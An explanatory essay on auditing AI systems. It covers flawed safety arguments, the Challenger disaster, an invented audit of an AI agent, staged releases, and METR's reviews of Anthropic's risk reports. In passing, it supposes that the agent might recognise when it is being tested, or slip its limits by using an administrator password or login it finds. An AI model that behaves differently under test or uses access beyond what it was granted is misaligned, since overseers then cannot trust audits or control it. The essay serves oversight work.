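Suppose a report concludes that the chance of a catastrophe is one in a billion. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that this is only the chance of a catastrophe if the report's argument is sound. If *X* is the catastrophe and *A* means that the argument is sound, the probability we want is:

P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*) × P(*A*) + P(*X* | not *A*) × P(not *A*)

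If there is a one in a thousand chance that the argument is flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe if it is, then the risk of catastrophe from a flawed argument alone is one in a million. That is a thousand times the report's own figure of one in a billion.

In the invented audit, suppose the auditor is 95 per cent confident in an argument that the agent's failure rate is one in a million, and thinks the rate would be one in a thousand if the argument is wrong. The expected number of failures per million tasks is:

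(0.95 × 1) + (0.05 × 1,000) = 0.95 + 50 ≈ 51

Nearly all of the expected number comes from the 5 per cent chance that the argument is wrong. If the company produced an equally trustworthy argument for a rate of one in a billion, the expected number would fall only from 51 to 50. Customers would still lose about $50 million a month to save $2 million.

These customers break even at an expected 2 serious actions per million tasks, so 95 per cent confidence in the argument was enough when the rate would be 20 per million if the argument was wrong. The table shows the expected number of serious actions per million tasks for different levels of confidence and different rates if the argument is wrong.

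| Confidence in the argument | 20 in a million if wrong | 100 in a million if wrong | 1,000 in a million if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1.95 | 5.95 | 51 |
| 99% | 1.19 | 1.99 | 11 |
| 99.9% | 1.02 | 1.10 | 2.0 |

The failure rate if the argument is wrong is usually the hardest number to estimate. A rate of one in a thousand would almost certainly have produced a failure in 10,000 fair tests, so it is plausible only if whatever is wrong with the argument also makes the tests unreliable. For example, the agent might recognise when it is being tested.

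Ord and colleagues suggest estimating separately how likely the theory, the model and the calculations are to be adequate. For the agent, the theory might be that it behaves the same way in tests as with customers, and the model might be the auditor's description of the customers' tasks. An auditor who is 98 per cent sure of the theory, 98 per cent sure of the model and 99 per cent sure of the calculations can be only about 95 per cent confident in the whole argument.

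Ord and colleagues found evidence that careful people make mistakes. Hospital staff got about 1 to 2 per cent of drug doses wrong, and about 11 per cent of statistical results in a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* had errors. In 1954 an American nuclear test exploded with a force of 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8 because the designers had overlooked a reaction in one of the ingredients.

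A particle accelerator at Brookhaven, in New York State, ran for five years on a flawed safety argument. The argument relied partly on the fact that the Earth and other bodies had survived similar collisions in nature. But if such collisions did destroy planets, anyone alive to consider the question would be on a planet that had been lucky. Physicists corrected the flaw and still found the risk to be tiny, but nobody could have relied on that result in advance.

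*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), a legal study that uses Ord and colleagues' argument, notes an even bolder claim by the physicist Michelangelo Mangano, who spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. It is hard to see how any single argument could be reliable enough to justify that number.

When a report's risk figure is already close to zero, the true risk can't be much lower. Ord and colleagues give this reply to the possible objection that an error could just as easily have made the figure too high. The reasoning also wouldn't forbid everything, although some worry that it would because nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. Nobody knows of a way in which dropping one could, and not dropping it seems just as likely to be disastrous.

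Their own argument could also be wrong. Even if the chance of that is 90 per cent, the estimate in their example would still be about one in ten million, or 100 times the report's figure.

A second, independent argument can reduce the chance of error, though never to zero. Mangano and a colleague used this approach when they analyzed the safety of black holes at the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator. They argued that any black holes would quickly evaporate, that stable ones would be unable to lose their electric charge, and that if both arguments failed, dangerous black holes would already have destroyed stars that we can still see. An auditor can likewise ask a developer for an argument that assumes the main one has failed.

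### Challenger

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart soon after launch in January 1986, killing all seven people on board. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the official report, Feynman writes that working engineers at NASA had put the chance of losing a shuttle at roughly 1 in 100, and managers at 1 in 100,000. At the managers' rate, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

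Estimates for the main engines varied just as widely. Engineers at the manufacturer said 1 in 10,000, NASA's engineers at the Marshall center said 1 in 300, and their managers said 1 in 100,000.

The shuttle had completed 24 flights by then, but this was almost no help in deciding who was right. Even at the failure rate the engineers estimated, there was a 79 per cent chance that all 24 would succeed.

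Some of those successful flights had shown warning signs. Hot gas had eroded the rubber rings that sealed joints in the booster rockets. On one flight, it had worn away a third of a ring's radius. In an experiment, a ring had failed only when cut three times as deep, so officials claimed a safety factor of three. Feynman objected that the rings weren't supposed to erode at all. If a beam in a new bridge cracks a third of the way through under its expected load, the design has failed, even though the bridge is still standing.

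The company could make the same mistake by citing the 20 serious actions its safeguards blocked in the auditor's tests as proof of a comfortable safety margin. The agent shouldn't have attempted those actions, and until someone understands why it did, its next attempt might be one the filter can't stop.

NASA also relaxed its standards. Originally, two samples of an engine part had to run for twice the certified time. When turbine blades cracked after the equivalent of 1,375 seconds at full power, NASA made 1,375 seconds the limit. It then argued that a cracked blade hadn't failed unless it broke. Feynman thought the flight schedule led to such changes, because engineers couldn't keep to it under the old criteria. An auditor should therefore compare the current definition of a failure with earlier ones, and ask what happened just before each change.

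Past success is still some evidence of safety. One commentator on Anthropic's 2025 sabotage report was unworried about the next generation of models mainly because people had used existing ones so much without anything close to a catastrophe. This evidence doesn't depend on whether a model can fake test results, but it is much weaker for a more capable successor.

### What the auditor can do

An auditor who can't justify enough confidence has several options besides approving the claim anyway.

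| Option | How it helps | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow the claim | The evidence may be enough for a smaller claim | Users get no assurance about the rest, and may not notice |
| Cap the system's reach | A mistake does less damage, so less confidence is enough | The system does less useful work |
| Require independent safeguards | A disaster needs several failures at once | Money, time and extra complexity |
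| Recommend a staged release with stopping rules | Real use provides evidence before most people depend on the system | The first users take the risk, and everyone else waits |
| Ask for deeper access | The auditor takes less on trust | More work, and more danger to secrets |
| Decline to give assurance | Nobody relies on an unjustified conclusion | The auditor may lose work, and the developer may release the system anyway |

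Developers sometimes narrow their own claims. Anthropic called its 2025 document on sabotage a "risk report" to emphasise that it wasn't arguing it had achieved a specific, predetermined level of risk. That was honest, but it left readers to decide how much risk was too much.

The British nuclear industry shows how independent safeguards can reduce the reliability required of any one system. Under guidelines that Littlewood and Strigini cite, nobody could claim that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands. A plant that needed greater reliability had to get it from separate safety equipment.

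Two independent safeguards that each miss one dangerous action in 10,000 would together miss one in 100 million. But in experiments, programs written by separate teams failed on the same inputs much more often than they would have if their failures were independent, partly because some inputs are hard for every team. If the second safeguard misses a tenth of what gets past the first, the pair will miss one in 100,000. The auditor should therefore test the second safeguard on cases that the first has missed.

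Deeper access doesn't always settle the matter either. METR had about 11 weeks with Anthropic's internal data to assess how much AI was speeding up the company's research. But METR says that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers on both sides remained uncertain.

A stopping rule needs a numerical threshold. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticises one developer's policy for not specifying what level of risk control would be enough. The policy promises to delay or withhold a system until the risks are under control, but without a specified level, the developer could keep that promise whatever it decided to do.

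If the auditor declines, someone still has to decide what to do with the system. Littlewood and Strigini suggest that requirements could be less strict early in a system's life, as long as people openly treat this as a political decision about acceptable risk.

### Two options in the invented audit

The auditor could ask the company to limit what the agent can do. Suppose the company stops the agent from changing access rights or sending files outside the customer's network, and keeps everything the agent deletes for another 30 days. Staff have to do some jobs themselves, so the saving falls from $2 to $1.50 a task, but the average damage from a serious action falls from $1 million to $20,000.

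At the expected rate of 51 in a million, customers would lose about $1 million a month and save $1.5 million. They would need only about 93 per cent confidence in the argument, compared with 99.9 per cent without the cap. The safety case's remaining 5.8 per cent doubt would be acceptable, even if the rate were one in a thousand when the argument was wrong.

This works only if the agent can't remove the cap by logging in with an administrator's password it finds, so the company would also have to require the physical key for administrator logins.

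The auditor could also recommend a staged release, in which 5 per cent of customers use the uncapped agent for six months. The company would switch it off everywhere after the first confirmed serious unauthorised action and restart it only after the auditor had examined the cause. Suppose customers notice and report a quarter of such actions.

| True rate | Serious actions in six months if nobody stops the agent | Chance that at least one report stops it |
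|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 0.3 | 7% |
| 20 in a million | 6 | 78% |
| 1,000 in a million | 300 | Practically certain |

At the highest rate, the first report would arrive after two or three days on average. By then the agent would have done about $4 million of damage, compared with $1 billion a month if every customer had it and nobody stopped it. The staged release is therefore very good at exposing the large error that pushed the expected rate up to 51 in a million, but less good at exposing a smaller one. If the claim is true, waiting costs the other 95 per cent of customers about $5.7 million.

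A staged release would offer little protection if a model could help someone make a biological weapon, because a person who wants to make one might be among the first 5 per cent of users.

### Who should have to prove what

Evidence about a dangerous system is often inconclusive, so the decision depends on who has the burden of proof. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes METR's estimate that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models were improving 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. If a law made a company pause once this pace had doubled, neither Anthropic nor a regulator could prove its case, because the interval includes values above and below 2. Anthropic would therefore have to pause if it had the burden of proof, but could continue if the regulator had it.

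A similar dispute has arisen over Anthropic's own statements. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic said in its public August report that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2", while in the private version it put the central estimate just below two and called a higher true figure plausible. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (thezvi) quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who thinks Anthropic seems to have already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

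*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that developers should carry the burden of proof because they should fully understand the threat from their products before selling them. It borrows the reasoning from a judge's dissent in a case about nuclear tests. He thought whoever threatens irreversible damage should have to show that it won't happen, since they hold most of the information. A weaker version of this precautionary principle allows governments to restrict a technology before anybody has proved it dangerous, but doesn't require them to.

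*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) suggests that governments should decide how much of each kind of harm to tolerate, and that developers should have to demonstrate that their models are safe. This would at least stop developers from setting the standard their own models have to meet.

The opposing argument is that delay also does harm. Littlewood and Strigini point out that human surgeons make many mistakes, so even a moderately dependable surgical robot would often make operations safer. Suppose surgeons lose one patient in 50 during some operation, and a robot has done 300 on similar patients without a death. That record supports only a death rate below 1 in 100, but patients would still be safer with the robot, and more would die if a regulator insisted on proof of a rate below one in a million.

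The robot replaces something dangerous, and it harms one patient at a time, so doctors can stop using it if it performs badly. A model that might help cause a pandemic adds a new danger for people who may gain nothing from it, and the harm would be irreversible. The case for making the developer prove safety is therefore much stronger for the model. Delay could still do harm if the model would also speed up medical research, and a regulator ought to take that harm into account.

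People in the industry don't agree about how to strike this balance. When Anthropic's chief executive called for slower development in September 2026, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, according to The Indian Express, while Jensen Huang of Nvidia and President Trump disagreed.

### Whether a partial audit informs or falsely reassures

Feynman thought the most serious consequence of NASA's exaggeration of the shuttle's reliability was that it encouraged ordinary citizens to fly in it as if it were as safe as an airliner. Christa McAuliffe, a schoolteacher, was among those who died on Challenger. An audit with a narrow scope could mislead the public in the same way.

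Official standards can also have this effect. Littlewood and Strigini say that one aviation software standard requires a very low failure probability and then, because nobody can prove it, allows certification by "some other, insufficient method". They accept that good practice is a reasonable way to get good results, but object that it doesn't show that a system has reached the required failure rate. Some engineers they respect conclude instead that the numbers themselves encourage self-delusion. Littlewood and Strigini reply that a calculation can usefully show how little confidence anyone is entitled to.

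The argument for partial audits is that without them, the public would have only the developer's account. In the post that ETV Bharat reproduces, Sam McCandlish of Anthropic says METR's work gives the public an independent view of progress that is otherwise hard to see from outside. He has an interest in saying so, but METR's reports did contain information that people couldn't have learned from Anthropic's published figures.

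An incomplete audit is probably most useful when it contradicts the developer. Readers can take METR's doubt about the early warning threshold seriously even without seeing the redacted evidence, since Anthropic had no obvious reason to want that doubt published. METR's agreement that the risk was low is less reassuring, because it suits Anthropic and readers can't check much of the evidence for it.

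## Writing the opinion and keeping it valid

In the opinion, an auditor has to tell buyers and ministers what they can rely on, even if they never read the evidence. The auditor also has to tell them when to stop relying on the opinion, because developers change their systems far more often than anyone audits them.

### The four forms of opinion

Financial auditors have four standard forms of opinion. Which one they give depends on whether they found errors or lacked evidence, and on how much of the accounts the problem affects.

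| Opinion | When a financial auditor gives it | Equivalent for the invented agent |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | The accounts give a fair picture in every important respect | The evidence supports the claim for every customer it covers |
| Qualified | One important item is wrong or lacks evidence, but the rest is sound | The evidence supports the claim, except for customers whose logs the auditor never saw |
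| Adverse | The errors are so serious and widespread that the accounts mislead | Customers' logs show 20 serious actions per million tasks |
| Disclaimer | The auditor couldn't get enough evidence, and the gap could affect the accounts as a whole | The company withheld all the logs |

Readers can easily mistake a disclaimer for an adverse opinion. An auditor gives an adverse opinion when there is good evidence that the claim is wrong, and a disclaimer when they can't tell whether it is right. A company that gets an adverse opinion has to fix its agent, while one that gets a disclaimer may only have to hand over the logs.

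AI auditors often have to judge both whether a developer's claim is likely to be true and whether the developer's argument establishes it. In May 2026, METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk from automated research was very low, but did not agree that Anthropic's report had shown this. None of the accountants' four forms of opinion quite fits that answer. METR instead judged the report's main claims on several dimensions, including whether Anthropic had supplied adequate information and whether its analysis was rigorous.

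An opinion should also describe its own limits near the top. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) begin their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* by saying that it is relatively lightweight, that they based it solely on Anthropic's internal report, and that Anthropic could have vetoed it. They add that Anthropic redacted nothing, and that its feedback led to minor changes but didn't alter their conclusions. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) notes that METR didn't check whether Anthropic was right to leave certain non-public evidence out of its report.

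### An opinion on the invented agent

Suppose the company has accepted the auditor's proposed limits on the agent, including the physical key for administrator logins, and has repeated the 6,000 tests that it had run on the wrong version. Hospitals and power companies refused to share their logs. The auditor could write:

> We examined the company's claim that, from January to June 2027, version 3.1 of its agent will take a serious unauthorised action in fewer than one in a million routine customer tasks. The claim assumes that the action filter, the approval step for deletions and the limits agreed in December 2026 are all in force. We are about 94 per cent confident in this claim for all customers except hospitals and power companies, whose logs we did not see. That figure is based on our judgment rather than measured directly. Our largest remaining doubt is that the agent might use a login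 that belongs to somebody else. The company gave us its other customers' logs, a version of the agent without safeguards, and private interviews with staff we chose. We did not see the model's architecture. The agent took no serious unauthorised action in our 10,000 tests. Without its safeguards, it took 20. We also relied on 30,000 tests that the company ran with administrator rights, and on proofs about the permission checker and the access controls. Our searches for concealed behaviour used methods that miss about half of the behaviours researchers plant. We assumed that the logs were complete. We give no opinion on attacks by outsiders, on tasks that are not routine, or on harm from actions that customers requested. The company removed customers' names and details of the filter from the public version, which does not affect our conclusion. This opinion lapses on 30 June 2027, or earlier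 if any of the attached conditions fails.

This is a qualified opinion, and the exception is in the same sentence as the conclusion because many buyers will read no further. Without the new limits, the auditor would probably have had to give a disclaimer, because the same evidence did not show that the claim was false but did not provide the confidence of about 95 per cent that customers needed.

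Customers can also use the opinion to calculate whether the agent is worth using. Suppose the failure rate would be one in a thousand if the auditor's argument were wrong. Then 94 per cent confidence implies about 61 serious actions per million tasks. The capped agent saves customers $1.5 million over those tasks, so it is worth using only if a serious action costs less than about $25,000 on average. The auditor expected the limits to reduce the average damage to $20,000. A customer with unusually valuable files should probably turn the agent down, even though the opinion is favourable.

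### METR's assessment of Anthropic's research

METR's assessment of 5 November 2026 is an example of an opinion whose readers can see only part of the evidence. METR asked whether Anthropic was improving its models faster than before, how much of any speed-up came from AI, and whether anything was likely to stop it.

METR conducted the audit from 12 August to 29 October, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). It studied training records and benchmark scores for unreleased models and interviewed key staff about 15 times. In a passage quoted by thezvi, METR explains that the agreed topics were broad but left out particularly sensitive ones. Anthropic refused a small number of METR's requests for data. METR didn't ask to try the unreleased models itself, as Brinsa points out, so the audit relied on records and interviews rather than new tests of those models.

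METR's central estimate was that Anthropic was improving its models' ability at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR said it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure was closer to 1.3 or 3 times. Most, but not all, of the METR staff involved agreed with the estimate.

The estimate depended partly on Anthropic's benchmark index, which combines scores from many tests. The index gave the figure of 1.9 times, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. According to Brinsa, that interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Under other assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, the figure ranges from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR said most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well. A reader who saw only the narrower interval would be too confident in the estimate.

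The estimated speed-up also depends on the baseline. Infobae reports that METR warned progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. If Anthropic's normal pace was a quarter faster than in that period, the speed-up would be about 1.5 times instead of 1.9. The index also measures tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate improvement at open-ended work.

METR's speed-up figure was higher than the 1.7 times Anthropic had reported with its model Haiku 5.5, because METR had access to newer, unreleased models and included them. With only the public models, thezvi notes, one could still argue that there had been a single jump and that the rate of progress hadn't otherwise changed.

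The cause of the speed-up is harder to establish than its size. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain it, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the increase in pace by October. But Anthropic's staff had no consensus on the share, and one researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. In informal Slack polls, staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their work. METR treated this as very weak evidence. Writing code 12 times as fast may not speed up research by the same amount, since someone can still spend most of the week waiting for a training run to finish.

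### What readers can believe after the redactions

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. In its report, quoted by The Indian Express, METR says the public now has to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal". How much more depends on the conclusion:

| METR's conclusion | What readers can see | What they can justifiably believe |
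|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's models are improving faster than before | The benchmark calculation, which gives a figure above 1 under every assumption METR reported | This is probably true, at least for tasks that are easy to mark |
| They are improving about twice as fast | A range of estimates, plus METR's judgment of the hidden evidence | Twice is a reasonable best guess, but the true figure could easily be 1.3 or 3 |
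| AI accounts for most of the speed-up | Weak polls and some remarks from interviews | METR thinks so, and readers have little with which to check it |
| Nothing will seriously slow progress in the next 12 months | Very little, since Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible obstacles | METR looked for obstacles and found none, but isn't confident it would have |

Sam McCandlish of Anthropic wrote, in a post that ETV Bharat reproduces, that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. This is only modest corroboration, because he used the same internal data and a company about to sell shares might be happy for investors to hear that its research is speeding up.

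Readers can put more weight on METR's criticism of Anthropic's public August report, which said that AI was speeding up research by less than a factor of 2. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. Outsiders couldn't have noticed this because the public report didn't include the figures.

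Redaction can leave an auditor confident enough in a claim while its readers are not. Suppose the company had instead removed most of the evidence from the opinion on the invented agent. A buyer thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that the auditor judged the hidden evidence properly, and would otherwise give the claim even odds. The buyer's confidence is then:

(0.90 × 0.94) + (0.10 × 0.50) ≈ 0.90

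Buyers need about 93 per cent confidence to use the capped agent, so this buyer should turn it down. If a second auditor read the hidden evidence and agreed with the judgment, and this raised the buyer's trust in the judgment to 98 per cent, the buyer's confidence would reach 93 per cent, which is just enough.

Anthropic asked for the redactions because the details could help other developers speed up. That is a good reason to hide a description of a training technique, since if rivals copied the technique, the whole industry would move faster and the danger METR was investigating would grow. It is a weaker reason to hide figures that show how much something improved but not how. Readers can't tell how much of the missing evidence is of each kind, and METR says some redactions are hard even to describe without revealing what Anthropic asked it to remove.

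Ajeya Cotra argues for openness about evidence of AI risk in general, and the case is particularly strong here because METR and Anthropic's researchers were both unsure how to interpret much of the hidden evidence. Review by other scientists would help most in that situation. As a compromise for audits in general, Brundage and colleagues suggest giving the public a redacted report and giving the full one to the company's board, its executives and, in some cases, a regulator. thezvi wants the US Congress to subpoena METR's full report.

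Researchers can also investigate the same question with public models. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published later in November, presents METR's evidence from such models. Outsiders can repeat tests on them without confidential information from Anthropic. But these tests will always miss whatever a company has built and not yet released, which is what raised METR's estimate.

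### How an opinion expires

An opinion on an AI system can go out of date because the developer is usually still changing the system. Company accounts rarely have this problem because they describe a year that is over. In its review of Anthropic's August risk report, METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models as of 15 July "were low". By the time METR published the review, 16 weeks after that date, Anthropic had finished training at least two newer internal models. METR correctly used the past tense, but readers concerned about Anthropic's models in November needed a different opinion.

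Brundage and colleagues warn that a correct conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. They recommend that every audit state its validity conditions, the facts that must stay true for the conclusion to hold, and that the conclusion lapse automatically if an important one fails. Anthropic's 2025 pilot report on sabotage used an early version of this approach. According to METR, Anthropic argued that its assessment would also apply to future models within a specified scope. This avoids a new assessment for every small update, but a developer that alone decides whether a model is within the scope has an incentive to interpret the scope broadly.

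The conditions attached to the opinion on the invented agent might cover these changes:

| Change | Evidence it undermines | Response |
|---|---|---|
| A new version of the model | Nearly all the tests | The opinion lapses until the auditor has tested the new version |
| A new tool | The proofs about what the agent can do | The auditor reviews the tool before customers get it |
| New kinds of customer or task | The estimate of how often the agent has administrator rights | The auditor recalculates the failure rate |
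| A reported serious action | The claim itself | The auditor investigates, and may suspend the opinion |
| A better method of finding hidden behaviour | The earlier search that found nothing | The auditor repeats the search |

New customers can invalidate the opinion even if the agent doesn't change. The company's 30,000 clean tests support a rate of one in a million only because the agent has administrator rights in 1 per cent of tasks. If the company sells the agent to small firms that grant those rights more often, and the share rises to 3 per cent, the same tests support a rate of only three in a million.

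One serious action doesn't prove the claim false, because even at a rate of exactly one in a million, the company should expect about one a month. Suppose customers notice and report a quarter of them. The auditor would then receive two or more reports in a given month about 3 per cent of the time at that rate, but 96 per cent of the time at 20 in a million. The auditor could therefore investigate after one report and suspend the opinion after two in the same month. Over six months, this rule would suspend the opinion on a true claim at most about 15 per cent of the time. That seems acceptable, since customers can go back to doing the work themselves for a few weeks.

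Brundage and colleagues would choose the type of check according to how quickly its subject changes. Auditors would examine things that change slowly, such as a company's governance and safety culture, in depth at regular intervals. A new release or serious incident would trigger an extra review. Software would continuously monitor things that can change quickly, such as the system's settings and behaviour. For the invented agent, a program could compare the fingerprint of the running software with the one in the audit report, check that the filter was on, and track the share of tasks run with administrator rights.

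The alerts should go directly to the auditor, because a company that has just won a large contract may be slow to report that its audit no longer applies. Customers also need a way to find out, since a PDF they saved in January will look just as valid in May. The auditor should keep a public page with the opinion's current status and print the page's address on every copy of the opinion.

### Who checks the auditor

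Auditors make mistakes too, and those who hold AI companies' secrets are attractive targets for thieves. In August, METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents. In March, attackers stole a key that gave them access to public models and ran up a substantial bill. In May, attackers probed METR's systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection METR had accidentally exposed. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but called both incidents near-misses. It deserves credit for publishing them, though outsiders have only the word of METR and its security consultants that nothing worse happened.

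Accreditation can test whether auditors are competent before they start work. Brundage and colleagues propose several grades of certificate with endorsements for particular subjects, since a team that excels at finding security holes may know nothing about biological viruses. A public register is a weaker check because, unless it has an entry test, being listed is little evidence of skill. It can still show who the auditors are and who owns them, and give people somewhere to complain.

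Letting buyers sue negligent auditors gives auditors a reason to be careful, but also a reason to write opinions too vague to prove wrong. One lost case could also close a small nonprofit auditor. Brundage and colleagues recommend legal protection for auditors who act in good faith and follow established good practice.

Repeat audits can catch mistakes directly, particularly if a different team gets the same evidence without seeing the first team's conclusion. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) describes a plan to periodically assess each AI company as a whole and combine the results into a public assessment of the industry. These assessments would show what had changed at the companies, but METR would probably miss the same things each time.

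Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in 2002, after the collapse of Enron, to supervise US financial auditors. Firms have to register with it before they can audit companies listed in the United States. It inspects their work and can fine them or bar them from the business. Fees from listed companies and brokers provide most of its funding. Brundage and colleagues want a similar nonprofit for AI. The government would approve its standards, and the nonprofit could take away an auditor's accreditation.

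Such a body would have few cases to learn from at first. If it reopened 20 AI audits and found no serious mistakes, up to about 14 per cent of audits could still have them, by the same reasoning that gives the 3/*n* bound. It could do more good at the start by deciding who picks the auditor, because punishing bad work afterwards does much less to stop a developer from avoiding the toughest auditor. Reuters reports that experts worry about evaluators' independence because Anthropic and OpenAI choose who reviews them.

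### What the rules require

The White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary, including its pledge to use an outside auditor. California has gone further by passing two laws on auditors. AB 1405 creates the state register, and SB 813 adopts Fathom's idea of independent verification organisations.

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, has the most detailed rules on outside evaluation. Signing is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed in 2025, and Meta refused. A company can sign to show that it meets its compulsory duties under the EU's AI Act. Those duties began in August 2025, and the Act as passed let the European Commission fine developers of general-purpose models from August 2026.

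The code's safety chapter covers the most capable models, which could cause large-scale harm. Signatories must give the EU's AI Office a report on each of these models that explains why they consider the risks acceptable and what would make that reasoning fail. They must update the report if something materially undermines the reasoning, such as new tools, further training, a change in how people use the model or a serious incident, and generally at least every six months for each company's most capable models. These are effectively validity conditions, although the developer writes them and decides when one has failed.

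Signatories also have to let qualified independent evaluators test the model, unless it is similar enough to one already shown to be safe, or they looked early for a qualified evaluator and couldn't find one. In the second case, they have to allow for the extra uncertainty when they assess the risk. Some developers may have an honest reason to use that exception, because there are only a few dozen organisations in the field and fewer still can test for biological weapons.
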